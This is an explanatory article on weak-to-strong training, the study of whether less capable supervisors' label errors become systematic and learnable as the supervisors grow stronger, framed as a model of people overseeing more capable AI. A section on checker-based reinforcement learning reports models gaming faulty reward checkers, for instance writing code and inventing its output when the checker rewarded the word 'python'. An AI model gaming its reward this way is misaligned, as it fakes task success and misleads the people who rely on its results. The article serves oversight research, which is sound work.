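# How supervisor errors change from random to systematic as supervisors grow stronger

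## What a weak supervisor is and what makes an error random or systematic

Weak-to-strong training teaches a machine-learning model using labels that a less capable model wrote. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "positive" for a film review, "incorrect" for a line of code, or the best move for a chess position. The less capable model, called the supervisor, gets some of these labels wrong. The more capable model, called the student, trains on all of them and often ends up more accurate than its supervisor. The size of this improvement depends partly on how many labels are wrong and partly on whether the errors follow a pattern, because random errors tend to cancel out, while the student can learn a pattern.

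Researchers study this arrangement as a model of a problem they expect, in which people are the weak supervisors and must judge the work of very capable AI systems without being able to check all of it. A better supervisor makes fewer errors, almost by definition. It is harder to say whether the remaining errors also change from random to systematic, partly because those two words have several meanings here.

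### The weak-to-strong experiment

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) set up the experiment in the form that later work has largely kept. The researchers split a dataset with known answers in half. They fine-tuned a small language model on the first half with the correct labels (fine-tuning is further training, on one task, of a model that has already learned from a large body of text). This small model, the supervisor, then labelled the second half, and the researchers fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels alone. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. That copy's performance, called the strong ceiling, is an estimate of how well the large model can do the task without the supervisor's errors.

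The split matters because a model can memorise the answers it trained on, so its labels show its real mistakes only on new examples. For the same reason, the researchers kept related examples, such as two questions about one passage, in the same half.

To score the student, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

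In one of their side experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that correctly named the object in a photograph 56.6% of the time. A student built on a newer network reached 60.7% after training on AlexNet's labels, and 63.7%, its ceiling, after training on correct ones. It gained 4.1 points out of a possible 7.1, a PGR of about 58%. A PGR of 100% means that the student matched its ceiling, and 0% means that it did no better than its supervisor. PGR can mislead because it is relative to each student's ceiling. A stronger student in the same experiment reached a higher accuracy, 64.2%, but its PGR was only 41.5% because its ceiling was 74.9%.

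The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. Students beat their supervisors in almost every case. The largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on the language datasets, while students usually recovered about a tenth of it on the preference task.

Those models are now out of date, but researchers still use the procedure. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) applies it to open models, using GPT-2 and a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences. Nine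 AI agents working in parallel then found a method that reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the same method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The researchers and the agents worked with the same supervisor and student, so a low PGR alone is weak evidence about the supervisor's errors. It may only mean that the training method failed to get around them.

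### Why random errors average away

Take a supervisor that answers yes-or-no questions and is right 60% of the time, with every mistake an independent accident. Now suppose that 101 training inputs are equivalent as far as the student can tell, and that they share one correct answer. The chance that most of their labels are right is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{101-k}\approx 0.98.$$

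Training resembles a vote. The usual training objective pushes the student's probability for each answer towards the frequency of that answer among inputs the student cannot tell apart, and the student then gives the more frequent answer. The same arithmetic underlies the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The chapter *Jury theorems* explains that such theorems typically assume that voters are independent and competent. In Condorcet's version, competent means right more often than not.

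This result no longer holds if the errors are not independent. For example, the supervisor might again be right on 60% of inputs but always mislabel the other 40%, which form a recognisable group, such as all questions containing a negation. Every additional label from that group repeats the mistake, so a student that fits these labels stays at 60% accuracy however much data it gets.

A supervisor's errors can also be partly random and partly systematic. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time on three quarters of the inputs and 30% of the time on the remaining quarter, which is recognisable. Its overall accuracy is again 60%, and its individual errors still look haphazard. Averaging raises accuracy on the larger group but lowers it on the smaller one, where the wrong answer is more common.

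| Supervisor, right 60% of the time overall | 1 label | 11 labels | 101 labels | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors everywhere | 60% | 75% | 98% | 100% |
| Right 70% of the time on most inputs, 30% on a recognisable quarter | 60% | 71% | 75% | 75% |
| Always wrong on a recognisable 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Each column gives the accuracy of a majority vote over the stated number of equivalent inputs. The share of inputs on which the right label is more frequent than the wrong one determines the last column.

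Majority votes among real models also fail to remove mistakes that the models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, and their accuracy averaged about 75%. A majority of fifteen independent voters with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. The actual majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model at 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Flawed questions explain some of this, since a few referred to a document that the models never received. These votes came from different models on one question, whereas a student averages one supervisor's labels over many similar inputs, but in both cases averaging doesn't cancel shared mistakes.

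### Kinds of label noise, and soft and hard labels

The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) and *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) distinguish three kinds of label noise. Let $y$ be the true class, $\tilde{y}$ the label and $x$ the input. Under symmetric noise, the simplest form of random error, a label is wrong with a fixed probability $\delta$ and is equally likely to be any of the $K-1$ wrong classes. Under class-dependent noise, the probabilities $P(\tilde{y}\mid y)$ differ between classes, so dogs may be mislabeled as cats more often than as ships, but every dog has the same chance of being mislabeled. Under instance-dependent noise, the probability is $P(\tilde{y}\mid x,y)$ and varies from one dog to the next. Islam and colleagues give the example of a photograph that loses contrast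 until only the dog's outline remains, which makes "cat" a plausible label.

Label errors in real datasets mostly seem to be instance-dependent. In *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) devised a statistical test and concluded that noise in real datasets is unlikely to depend on the class alone. The kind of noise can also affect how well a training method works. Islam and colleagues found that two popular methods for learning from noisy labels failed on noise from degraded images, though they had handled comparable amounts of noise from unreliable labellers.

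Burns and colleagues described their supervisors' errors as instance-dependent. This is true of any trained network's errors, because the network is a fixed function of its input, even if nothing simpler than the network itself fully describes which inputs it gets wrong. A model's errors can therefore only approximate noise-like errors, meaning wrong labels that nothing in the input predicts. One method from Wen and colleagues uses this dependence on the input to correct labels. It estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example from features such as the supervisor's confidence and which label the untrained student favors. The method reached a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences, but gained only half a point, within the margin of error, when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data.

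Labels also differ in whether they record the supervisor's doubt. A soft label is a probability, such as 70% "yes", and a hard label rounds that to "yes". Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language datasets and hard ones for chess, where the label was the supervisor's single most likely move. *Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training* (2024) proves that if a supervisor's probabilities are exactly right, a student trained on labels drawn at random with those probabilities also learns the right probabilities, while a student trained on rounded labels does not. Rounding can also create a pattern of errors. If a supervisor gives the wrong answer a 51% probability on every question of some type, the hard labels for that type are all wrong, while the soft ones barely push the student towards either answer.

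### Five senses of "systematic"

A systematic error is a wrong label that recurs in a pattern. People use the term for at least five kinds of recurrence, and each needs a different test.

An error can be called systematic if it repeats when the same model answers again. This definition applies to models that generate answers with some randomness. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) collected at least 30 answers per question from a fixed model and split its error into a constant part and a varying part. Error-incoherence is the varying part's share of the total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if all of its error comes from variation. A supervisor that outputs class probabilities gives the same label every time, so all its errors are trivially systematic in this sense.

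*The error survives retraining.* Training involves chance in the starting weights and the order of the examples, and a random seed fixes both. *Reducing Model Churn* (Hidey, Liu and Goel, 2022) describes how conversational systems change their predictions when engineers retrain them on the same data with a new seed. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) documents the same effect in image classifiers, where retrained networks disagreed more often on the images they got wrong. These were small networks by present standards. In weak-to-strong training, the student learns from the labels of a single supervisor training run, so an error that arose by chance in that run can still form a regular pattern in the student's training data.

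*Other models share the error.* Accuracy is a poor guide to whether models make the same errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models that are each right half the time may fail on entirely different questions, so measures of shared error have to subtract the overlap expected from accuracy alone.

An error can be called systematic if features of the input predict it, as in instance-dependent noise. This definition is too broad for studying what affects a student, because it includes errors the student can't learn to predict. For example, a labelling program might flip a label whenever a long checksum of the text ends in zero. The input determines every one of these errors, but no ordinary student will ever find the rule, so the flips look random to the student and average away.

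*A given student can learn the error.* Under this definition, whether an error is systematic depends on the student. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student ends with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the supervisors' largest error lies in a direction that the student can represent. Burns and colleagues had already found, using artificial errors, that equally accurate labels can produce very different students. They also expected the amount of data to matter. With unlimited data, they expected a student fitting the weak labels to imitate its supervisor perfectly, with a PGR of zero.

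A single error can be systematic in some of these senses and not in others. Suppose a small model labels film reviews and, through an accident of its training run, treats the word "Danish" as a sign of a bad review. It repeats the mistake each time it labels the same review. Because a word in the input predicts the error, a student that reads the reviews can learn it. But the error disappears when someone retrains the model with a new seed, and no other model makes it. Someone who compared several models to find systematic errors would therefore classify this one as random, even though the student would still learn it.

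Confidence is separate from all five properties. A supervisor can assign 99% probability to a wrong answer it gives only once, or 51% to a wrong answer it gives to every question of a certain type. Confidence matters because soft labels pass it on to the student, and some training methods keep only the supervisor's most confident labels.

### The hypothesis of a shift, and its rivals

The hypothesis is most exact when stated in terms of learnable errors, because those are the errors that directly affect what a student ends up doing. For a fixed task, student and training method, let $e$ be the supervisor's error rate and $s$ the share of its errors that the student can learn. Under the hypothesis, $s$ is close to zero for very small supervisors and rises as supervisors grow stronger.

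The hypothesis is that a larger share of a stronger supervisor's errors is learnable, which leaves open whether the student learns more errors in total. Suppose, for illustration, that a small supervisor errs on 40% of inputs and a tenth of those errors are learnable. It then passes on errors for 4% of inputs. A larger supervisor that errs on 20% of inputs, with half of those errors learnable, passes on errors for 10% and is the worse teacher despite being more accurate. A still larger one that errs on 3% can pass on errors for at most 3%, however learnable they are. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if the strongest supervisors remain the best ones to learn from.

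Researchers cannot measure $s$ directly, but they can check whether stronger models' errors overlap more with those of other models, whether stronger models are more confident when they are wrong, and whether students repeat a larger share of stronger supervisors' mistakes. Only the last check comes close to measuring $s$. Errors that many models share or make with great confidence may be learnable, but neither property shows that they are.

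There are three views of how the answer will come out:

- The shift view is that weak models miss in all directions while capable ones converge on the same attractive wrong answers. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes grow more alike with capability, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports more correlated errors among more accurate models.
- The opposite view is that small models lean on crude rules and so fail in regular ways, while large ones have outgrown those rules and fail erratically on the hard questions that are left. Hägele and colleagues found larger models to be the more incoherent ones in several settings, though not on easy tasks.
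- The student-relative view is that a supervisor's errors are neither random nor systematic until one says who is learning from them. Li and Cai argue along these lines, and in the linear models of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) the student copies its teacher's error in the directions it learns and strongly dampens it in the rest.

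## What students learn from random and from patterned label errors

All three views assume that the pattern of a supervisor's errors affects the student, not just their number. Researchers can test this by holding label accuracy fixed and changing only which labels are wrong. If the student performs the same each time, it hardly matters whether errors are random or systematic. Burns and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind in 2023, and other groups have since compared random and patterned errors in medical images, support messages, arithmetic and reward signals.

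### Supervisors whose errors the student can copy exactly

The first experiment replaced fine-tuning with linear probes. A linear probe is a classifier that gives a yes-or-no answer based on a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, leaving the model unchanged. Burns and colleagues took the activations of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family on SciQ, a dataset of science questions. Each question became a list of $d$ numbers, and each supervisor saw only the first $k$ of them. The researchers trained the supervisors on 10,000 correctly labeled examples, then used the supervisors to label another 13,000. They trained a student on those labels and let it see all $d$ numbers.

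This design guarantees that the student can copy its supervisor. The supervisor answers yes to an input $x$ when

$$w_1x_1+\dots+w_kx_k+b>0.$$

A student with the same first $k$ weights as its supervisor and zeros elsewhere gives the same answer as the supervisor to every question. It fits the labels perfectly, so training doesn't push it to use the extra numbers, even though they would help with the true task. The students did hardly better than their supervisors. On new questions, they agreed with the supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have learned some of the mistakes too. Agreement was not perfect, probably because the data were limited and the training mildly penalised large weights.

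The researchers then made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct answers at random. Such errors average out given enough data, as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped, and students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels themselves.

A third version combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from the 300-feature supervisor ($k=300$). The student recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips. Training had removed the added noise and kept the supervisor's own mistakes. This fits with what the researchers found when fine-tuning whole models: adding random noise to a real supervisor's labels made students reproduce the labels less well early in training, but it did not make the students better in the end.

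The probes also show that a weak supervisor's errors need not be random. A supervisor with very small $k$ is weak because it lacks information that the student has, but its mistakes are a fixed function of a few numbers that the student can read. This follows from the design of the probes, and real small models may be weak for other reasons.

### Six sets of equally accurate labels

For the second experiment, Burns and colleagues returned to fine-tuning and to their language datasets. One set of labels came from a real supervisor. They made the other five by taking correct labels and flipping as many as that supervisor had got wrong. They flipped random examples in one set, the longest in another, and the shortest in a third. For the last two, they used the strong-ceiling model's confidence to choose the flips. In one set they flipped the examples where that model was least confident, and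 in the other those where it was right and most confident. Flipping the examples that are hard for the strong model imitates a pattern the researchers consider natural, in which a supervisor does well on easy examples and badly on hard ones.

PGR varied widely between the six sets, although all had the same accuracy. Errors that were harder for the student to imitate generally produced better students, and random flips were among the easiest to overcome.

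Training also progressed differently on each set of labels. On a real supervisor's labels, the student often improved at the true task for a while and then began to fit the supervisor's errors. When the wrong labels were on the longest examples, it began fitting the errors much sooner, as one would expect for a rule as simple as length. With random flips, the student often kept improving throughout. Real supervisors' errors therefore fell between the other two kinds in how quickly these students learned them.

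The damage from a learnable error therefore depends on when training stops. On the language datasets, choosing the training step with the best true accuracy gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. This choice requires the correct labels, so it can serve only as a diagnostic. The confidence loss doesn't require them. It adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor's labels, and it reduced the late copying of errors.

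### Writing the supervisor's answer into the question

In the third experiment, Burns and colleagues kept the labels the same and changed only the inputs, adding the supervisor's answer to every prompt in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then reproduce every label, right or wrong, by copying one word from the prompt.

Average PGR fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original prompts. With the confidence loss, it fell to 0.046, from about 0.8. Results with the confidence loss varied widely between tasks. It still helped on several but did very little on most.

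The two versions had identical labels, so they had the same accuracy and were wrong on the same examples. Nobody could have predicted the difference by studying the supervisor alone. The result fits Li and Cai's theory, in which a student adopts the part of the error that it can represent. But this is an extreme case, because copying a word is easier than any of the tasks, and the student could do that instead of learning the task. The experiment therefore doesn't show how students treat errors that are only fairly easy to predict. The researchers ran it because future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, which would make people's errors easy for them to copy.

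### A real model's errors against random flips

Artificial error patterns, such as mislabelling the longest examples, may be unusually easy to learn. A stricter test compares a trained model's actual errors with random flips at the same rate. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) makes this comparison on medical images. The supervisor was BiomedCLIP, a 400-million-parameter model trained on medical pictures and their captions, which labelled the images without training on the task. The students were small image classifiers trained on these labels and a few correct ones.

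The table gives the students' AUC, averaged over classes when a task has several. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. All students had 100 correct labels. The researchers added 50,000 weak labels for the tissue samples and 5,000 for each of the other two tasks.

| Task | Error rate of the added labels | Correct labels only | BiomedCLIP's labels added | Randomly flipped labels added |
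|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in tissue samples | 27.2% | 0.868 | 0.847 | 0.958 |
| Eight skin diagnoses | 20.5% | 0.656 | 0.605 | 0.798 |
| Fifteen chest X-ray labels | 28.3% | 0.539 | 0.619 | 0.575 |

The tissue samples are the cleanest test because the task has two equally common answers. Adding 50,000 randomly flipped labels to 10 correct ones brought the student to an AUC of 0.946, which students trained only on correct labels needed between 1,000 and 5,000 labels to reach. Adding 50,000 labels from BiomedCLIP instead brought it to 0.844, which takes between 50 and 100 correct labels. A larger student didn't help much, as the AUC of students that learned mainly from BiomedCLIP stayed between 0.841 and 0.865 across six architectures with 8 to 89 million parameters.

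The gap on the skin images is harder to interpret because two sets of labels can have the same nominal error rate but carry very different amounts of information. The researchers asked BiomedCLIP only whether a lesion was malignant or benign and copied that answer across eight diagnoses, so its labels could not distinguish the diagnoses. The flipped labels still contained the correct diagnosis most of the time.

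On the chest X-rays, by contrast, students did better on the errors of the real model, BiomedCLIP, than on random ones. Most of the conditions there are rare. If 2% of patients have a condition, it appears in 100 of 5,000 images. Flipping 28.3% of the labels at random leaves about 72 of those 100 correctly marked and wrongly marks nearly 1,400 others, so only about one positive label in twenty is right. Such noise would average out with unlimited data, but 5,000 images are far too few. BiomedCLIP's labels were based only on whether an X-ray looked abnormal, but they still correlated with most of the conditions. For pulmonary edema, the student's AUC was 0.799 on BiomedCLIP's labels and 0.592 on the random flips.

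So random errors are less harmful than patterned ones when the task is balanced and data are plentiful, but this advantage can disappear when either condition fails. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites similar evidence from text, a 2022 finding that the language model BERT withstood artificial label noise but degraded substantially under realistic instance-dependent noise. The paper's own experiments compare flipped labels with typing and grammar errors but do not vary the pattern of the flips.

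### When there are many ways to be wrong

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, but on tasks with more options, a supervisor's errors can scatter over many wrong answers or collect on one. To be the most common label, the correct answer only has to appear more often than each wrong answer. A supervisor that is right 40% of the time still gives the correct answer most often if its errors spread evenly over three wrong options, at 20% each, but not if they all fall on the same one.

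This probably explains a result in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025). Models that worked on numbers of up to 20 digits remained accurate after a final round of training with up to 80% of the labels replaced at random. Random replacements seldom match each other because there are so many possible wrong answers. When the models trained on their own answers, they did worse than when they trained on randomly corrupted labels of comparable accuracy. The supervisor in that case was an earlier stage of the student, which may make its errors especially easy to copy.

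In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) compared random and patterned label errors. They fine-tuned a model with about 395 million parameters that reads a message and picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle it. Trained on 2,818 clean examples, the model was right on 86.9% of new ones. Replacing 20% of the training labels with other options at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. When each wrong label was instead the option that models trained on clean labels most often confuse with the right one, the same share of errors lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, close to the 8.7 points lost with 40% random errors.

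Each of these figures comes from a single training run. The authors also tried a much simpler classifier, based on counts of words and letter sequences, with three runs per condition. It lost 6.9 points with random errors and 10.1 with confusable ones, so at least the direction of the difference does not depend on a single run.

The design cannot show what causes the difference. Unlike the random errors, the confusable errors always replace a given correct option with the same wrong one, and that wrong option is already plausible to the model. Khan and Misri did not separate these two factors, which would require a run that pairs each option with a fixed but arbitrary partner. They also identified the confusable pairs from the same items on which they later tested the model, which could exaggerate the harm but not hide it.

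A small calculation suggests that the plausibility of wrong labels matters. With 20% errors, clear-cut messages still get the correct label 80% of the time, so the correct option should remain the most common even if every error goes to the same wrong option. On borderline messages, such errors can change which option is most common. Suppose that messages of some type are about logins 55% of the time and about passwords 45% of the time. If a fifth of login labels become "password", and a fifth of password labels become some third option, "login" ends up with 44% of the labels and "password" with 47%, so the better answer is no longer the most common label. Uniformly random errors at this rate can never change which option is most common.

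The question also arises for models that learn from text rather than from labels. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers (the usual architecture of language models) from scratch on worked mathematics problems, with equal amounts of correct and false solutions. In one series the false solutions followed between one and ten rules, and a random draw decided which rule applied to each problem. The obvious measure is pair accuracy: how often the model finds a correct solution more probable than one false solution to the same problem. The second measure, aggregate share, compares the correct solution with all the possible false ones together:

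$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}.$$

| Number of false rules | Pair accuracy | Aggregate share of the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

A model that simply reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score well on pair accuracy once falsehoods are varied, so these models' high scores don't establish that they favour the truth. With ten rules, such a model would give the correct solution a probability of 50% and each false one 5%. It would rank the correct solution higher in every pairwise comparison, yet the correct solution would be no more likely than all the false ones combined, and its share would stay at 50% for any number of rules. Krestnikov used the rise in pair accuracy as the main evidence in an earlier version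 of the paper, and now uses it as a warning about the measure.

The aggregate share can fall even if the models haven't learned to favour false solutions, because these very small models, with 3.5 million parameters, spread some probability over answers they had never seen. Including more false solutions in the sum adds more of this stray probability. In a related test, a model of the same size trained on entirely correct text gave the correct solution a share of only 64.1%, while one with 86 million parameters gave it 99.7%.

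The contrast was weaker but still present at 86 million parameters, where that distortion was small. The correct solution had a share of 59.0% when the false solutions were random and 48.8% when they followed one rule. The second figure is close to what frequency alone would give. The correct solution did have an advantage over one false rule that was constructed differently, so following a single rule does not always remove that advantage.

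A student that has to give one answer benefits when random errors are split among many false answers, even if the split reveals no preference. When models with 86 million parameters wrote out solutions by choosing the most probable symbol at each step, those trained on random errors solved 52.8% of problems and those trained on one false rule solved 35.5%. Yes-or-no labels don't give this advantage, because all the errors on a question fall on the same wrong answer.

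In a further experiment by Krestnikov, the false answers came from a known list, and each condition used a different method to choose among them. In models with 474 million parameters, the correct answer had a share of 54.9% when the choice was random and 43.4% when it depended on the last digit of one number in the problem. In another condition, the choice depended on a remainder calculated from all the numbers in the problem. No model of any size learned this rule, and the correct answer's share was 54.8%, so the rule had practically the same effect as random errors.

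The 43.4% figure calls for some caution because it could partly reflect lower confidence in the correct answer, which remained more probable than the false answer the rule picked. The random and unlearnable conditions also drew on a wider range of false answers than the learnable one.

### Errors that the student can seek out

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes answers and a program, the checker, rewards the ones it accepts. A wrong verdict acts like a wrong label. Ordinary labels are fixed before training begins, but here the model can change its answers during training and so trigger some of the checker's errors more often.

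Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added chosen faults to a correct checker and used it to train models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimal numbers. Moderate random errors mainly slowed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the model could stop using that format. Accepting wrong answers did more harm. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, give the figures. A model that got 85.6% of sums right when trained with a correct checker stalled at 64.3% when the checker accepted anything containing "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python".

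Both faults reward a single word, but their effects differed because a model can put "Certainly" in front of a properly worked sum, whereas models rewarded for "python" began writing code and making up its output instead of doing the arithmetic. Neither the kind of fault nor its initial frequency predicted this difference. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues found that a checker with fewer errors did more damage. Accepting near misses on one side of the true answer could make training collapse, while accepting them on both sides only made it stall.

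Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They took the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, so the two papers don't support it independently. Their review also shows that random errors can seriously harm some models. With 40% of the rewards flipped, one Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without flips, but a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were flipped.

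### What artificial errors leave open

Together, these experiments strongly support the shared premise. But in most of them the researchers chose the error pattern, so the results don't show which pattern a real supervisor of a given size produces. Burns and colleagues point out that random flips make generalisation look easy and are very unlike the errors people would make. Khan and Misri likewise warn that neither of their two kinds of error imitates human annotators.

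They made one attempt to see which kind of error real labelling errors resemble. A second language model labelled their test items and disagreed with the original answer on 33 multiple-choice items. It chose the confusable partner in 16 of these (about 48%), compared with the 27% expected from picking among the wrong options at random. When they recalculated which options are confusable without the disputed items, the number fell to 11 (33%), which is compatible with chance. That one model's errors may therefore lean towards confusable options, but more than half of them fall elsewhere.

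A more direct test would take the comparison that Xu and colleagues made on tissue samples, for only one real supervisor, and repeat it for several real supervisors of increasing strength. For each supervisor, one student would train on the supervisor's labels and another on correct labels flipped at random at the same rate. If the smallest supervisors err almost at random, their two students should perform nearly equally, and the gap between students, relative to the number of errors, should grow as supervisors improve. The task would have to be balanced and the data plentiful, or the random flips would themselves harm the student, as they did on the chest X-rays. Burns and colleagues included such a series in their linear probe experiments, with supervisors that saw more and more features, but their design ensured that the student could copy even the weakest supervisor.

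## The case that stronger supervisors make more systematic errors

The argument for a shift starts from the idea that learners make fewer mistakes as they improve, but the remaining ones follow a rule, which someone could learn by studying their answers. For example, a pupil who understands nothing about subtraction writes down arbitrary digits, and nobody could predict the next wrong answer. A better pupil works column by column but always takes the smaller digit from the larger. This pupil answers 26 to 52 − 38 instead of 14, and makes the same mistake whenever a column requires borrowing. An even better pupil borrows correctly except from a zero, and answers 577 to 504 − 27 instead of 477.

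Supervisors may develop in the same way. A model that has learned little about a task must rely on accidental features of the input, and a student is unlikely to work out how those features led to the answer. A model that has learned a lot relies on rules that usually work, so most of its remaining errors occur where such a rule is plausible but wrong. A strong student has probably learned similar rules in its own training, so it would easily represent these errors. In the notation of the first section, the error rate $e$ falls while the learnable share $s$ rises. The finding by Goel and colleagues that more capable models make more similar mistakes fits this account.

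The argument could fail because weak supervisors can also make systematic errors. The pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger is weak at subtraction, yet all of that pupil's mistakes follow the same rule. The hypothesis therefore holds only if the weakest supervisors are close to guessing, not merely bad at the task.

### Chess players as supervisors

The experiment that comes closest to testing this used people as supervisors. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to play chess by imitating amateurs. They used about a billion games from the website Lichess, where a player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses. They trained separate models on players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500.

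Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a chess game. Its training data included the moves and the result, but not the board, the rules or any assessment of a move. To rate a model, the researchers had it play 300 games against Stockfish at three reduced strengths, whose Lichess ratings they had already measured.

When the models almost always played their most probable move, those trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, roughly 500 and 200 points above their best supervisors. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its supervisors.

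The way the models chose their moves was essential to this result. A model gives each possible output $y$ a probability $p(y)$, and sampling at temperature $\tau$ selects it with probability

$$p_\tau(y)=\frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^{1/\tau}}.$$

At $\tau=1$ the model plays each move about as often as the players did. A low temperature turns this imitation into a vote among the players, in which the most popular move wins. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the right move and 30% play each of two blunders. At $\tau=0.1$ the model plays the right move 90% of the time, and at $\tau=0.001$, the lowest setting in the experiment, it almost always does.

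Zhang and colleagues prove that if every supervisor is equally likely to face every position, a perfect imitator cannot beat its best supervisor without low-temperature sampling. The imitator's expected result is then the average of the supervisors' expected results, so it can't exceed the best supervisor's. They also prove that a low temperature can correct the errors of a single supervisor who plays perfectly apart from occasional random moves, which is the ideal case of noise-like errors.

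Players rated 1000 are clearly not like that. The model trained on them chose Stockfish's top move 22.6% of the time at $\tau=1$ and 29.6% of the time at $\tau=0.001$. Lowering $\tau$ raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points, mainly through large improvements in a small number of positions. We would expect this if weak players make individual blunders at critical moments and the vote removes them. But if all their errors were of this kind, an ideal student would have played perfectly, and this one stopped at about 1500. Either weak players share many of their mistakes, or the student did not learn everything it could have from their games.

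### Why the model trained on better players gained nothing

Zhang and colleagues explain the failure at 1500 in nearly the same terms as the hypothesis. They suggest that one can think of a 1000-rated player as a noisy 1500-rated player, but not of a 1500-rated player as a noisy 2000-rated player. If so, a vote among the better players would correct few of their errors.

To check this, they measured how varied the players' moves were. They looked at positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games and calculated the normalised entropy,

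$$H=-\frac{\sum_y f(y)\log_2 f(y)}{\log_2 n},$$

where $f(y)$ is the share of players who chose move $y$ and $n$ is the number of legal moves. $H$ is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if the players spread evenly over all of them. Its average was highest in the games of players up to 1000, lower for those up to 1300, and lowest for those up to 1500, as the researchers had predicted.

Entropy also falls when players make fewer errors. Suppose a position has ten legal moves, and players find the best one half the time and otherwise pick one of the others at random. $H$ is then 0.78. If they find the best move 80% of the time and otherwise still pick at random, $H$ drops to 0.41, although the errors are just as random. A better test would exclude the good moves and measure whether the bad ones concentrate on fewer options as ratings rise. The measure also leaves out most of the middle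 game, because after about move 16 most positions occur only once in the data.

Another explanation is that the student may have reached its own limit. Two models with different supervisors ended up at about the same rating, which a limit near 1500 would also produce. Model size matters at this scale. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two models of the same general kind on identical games. The 25-million-parameter model won 46% of its games against Stockfish's lowest level, and the 50-million-parameter model won 64%. Both models were trained on the same supervisors' errors, so those errors can't have been all that held the smaller model back.

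Such models can, however, play well below what their size allows. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a model with 210 million parameters on people's games, and it beat a public chess model 13 times its size that had also learned without rewards or search. Both networks are much larger than the ones in the 2024 experiment, so the comparison does not show whether 50 million parameters are enough to play above 1500.

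The training procedure may also have limited the models. Zhang and colleagues list 100,000 training steps, but a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) that shrinks over 400,000. If the schedule ran as listed, training stopped while the learning rate was still about 87% of its peak, and more steps might have improved the models. A fourth model, trained the same way on players rated up to 2000, would help separate the explanations. If it also stopped near 1500, the players' errors would not be the reason.

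The chess results support the hypothesis better for weak supervisors than for strong ones. Weak players make many errors that a vote removes, but the experiment doesn't establish that better players' errors are more systematic.

### Many supervisors or one

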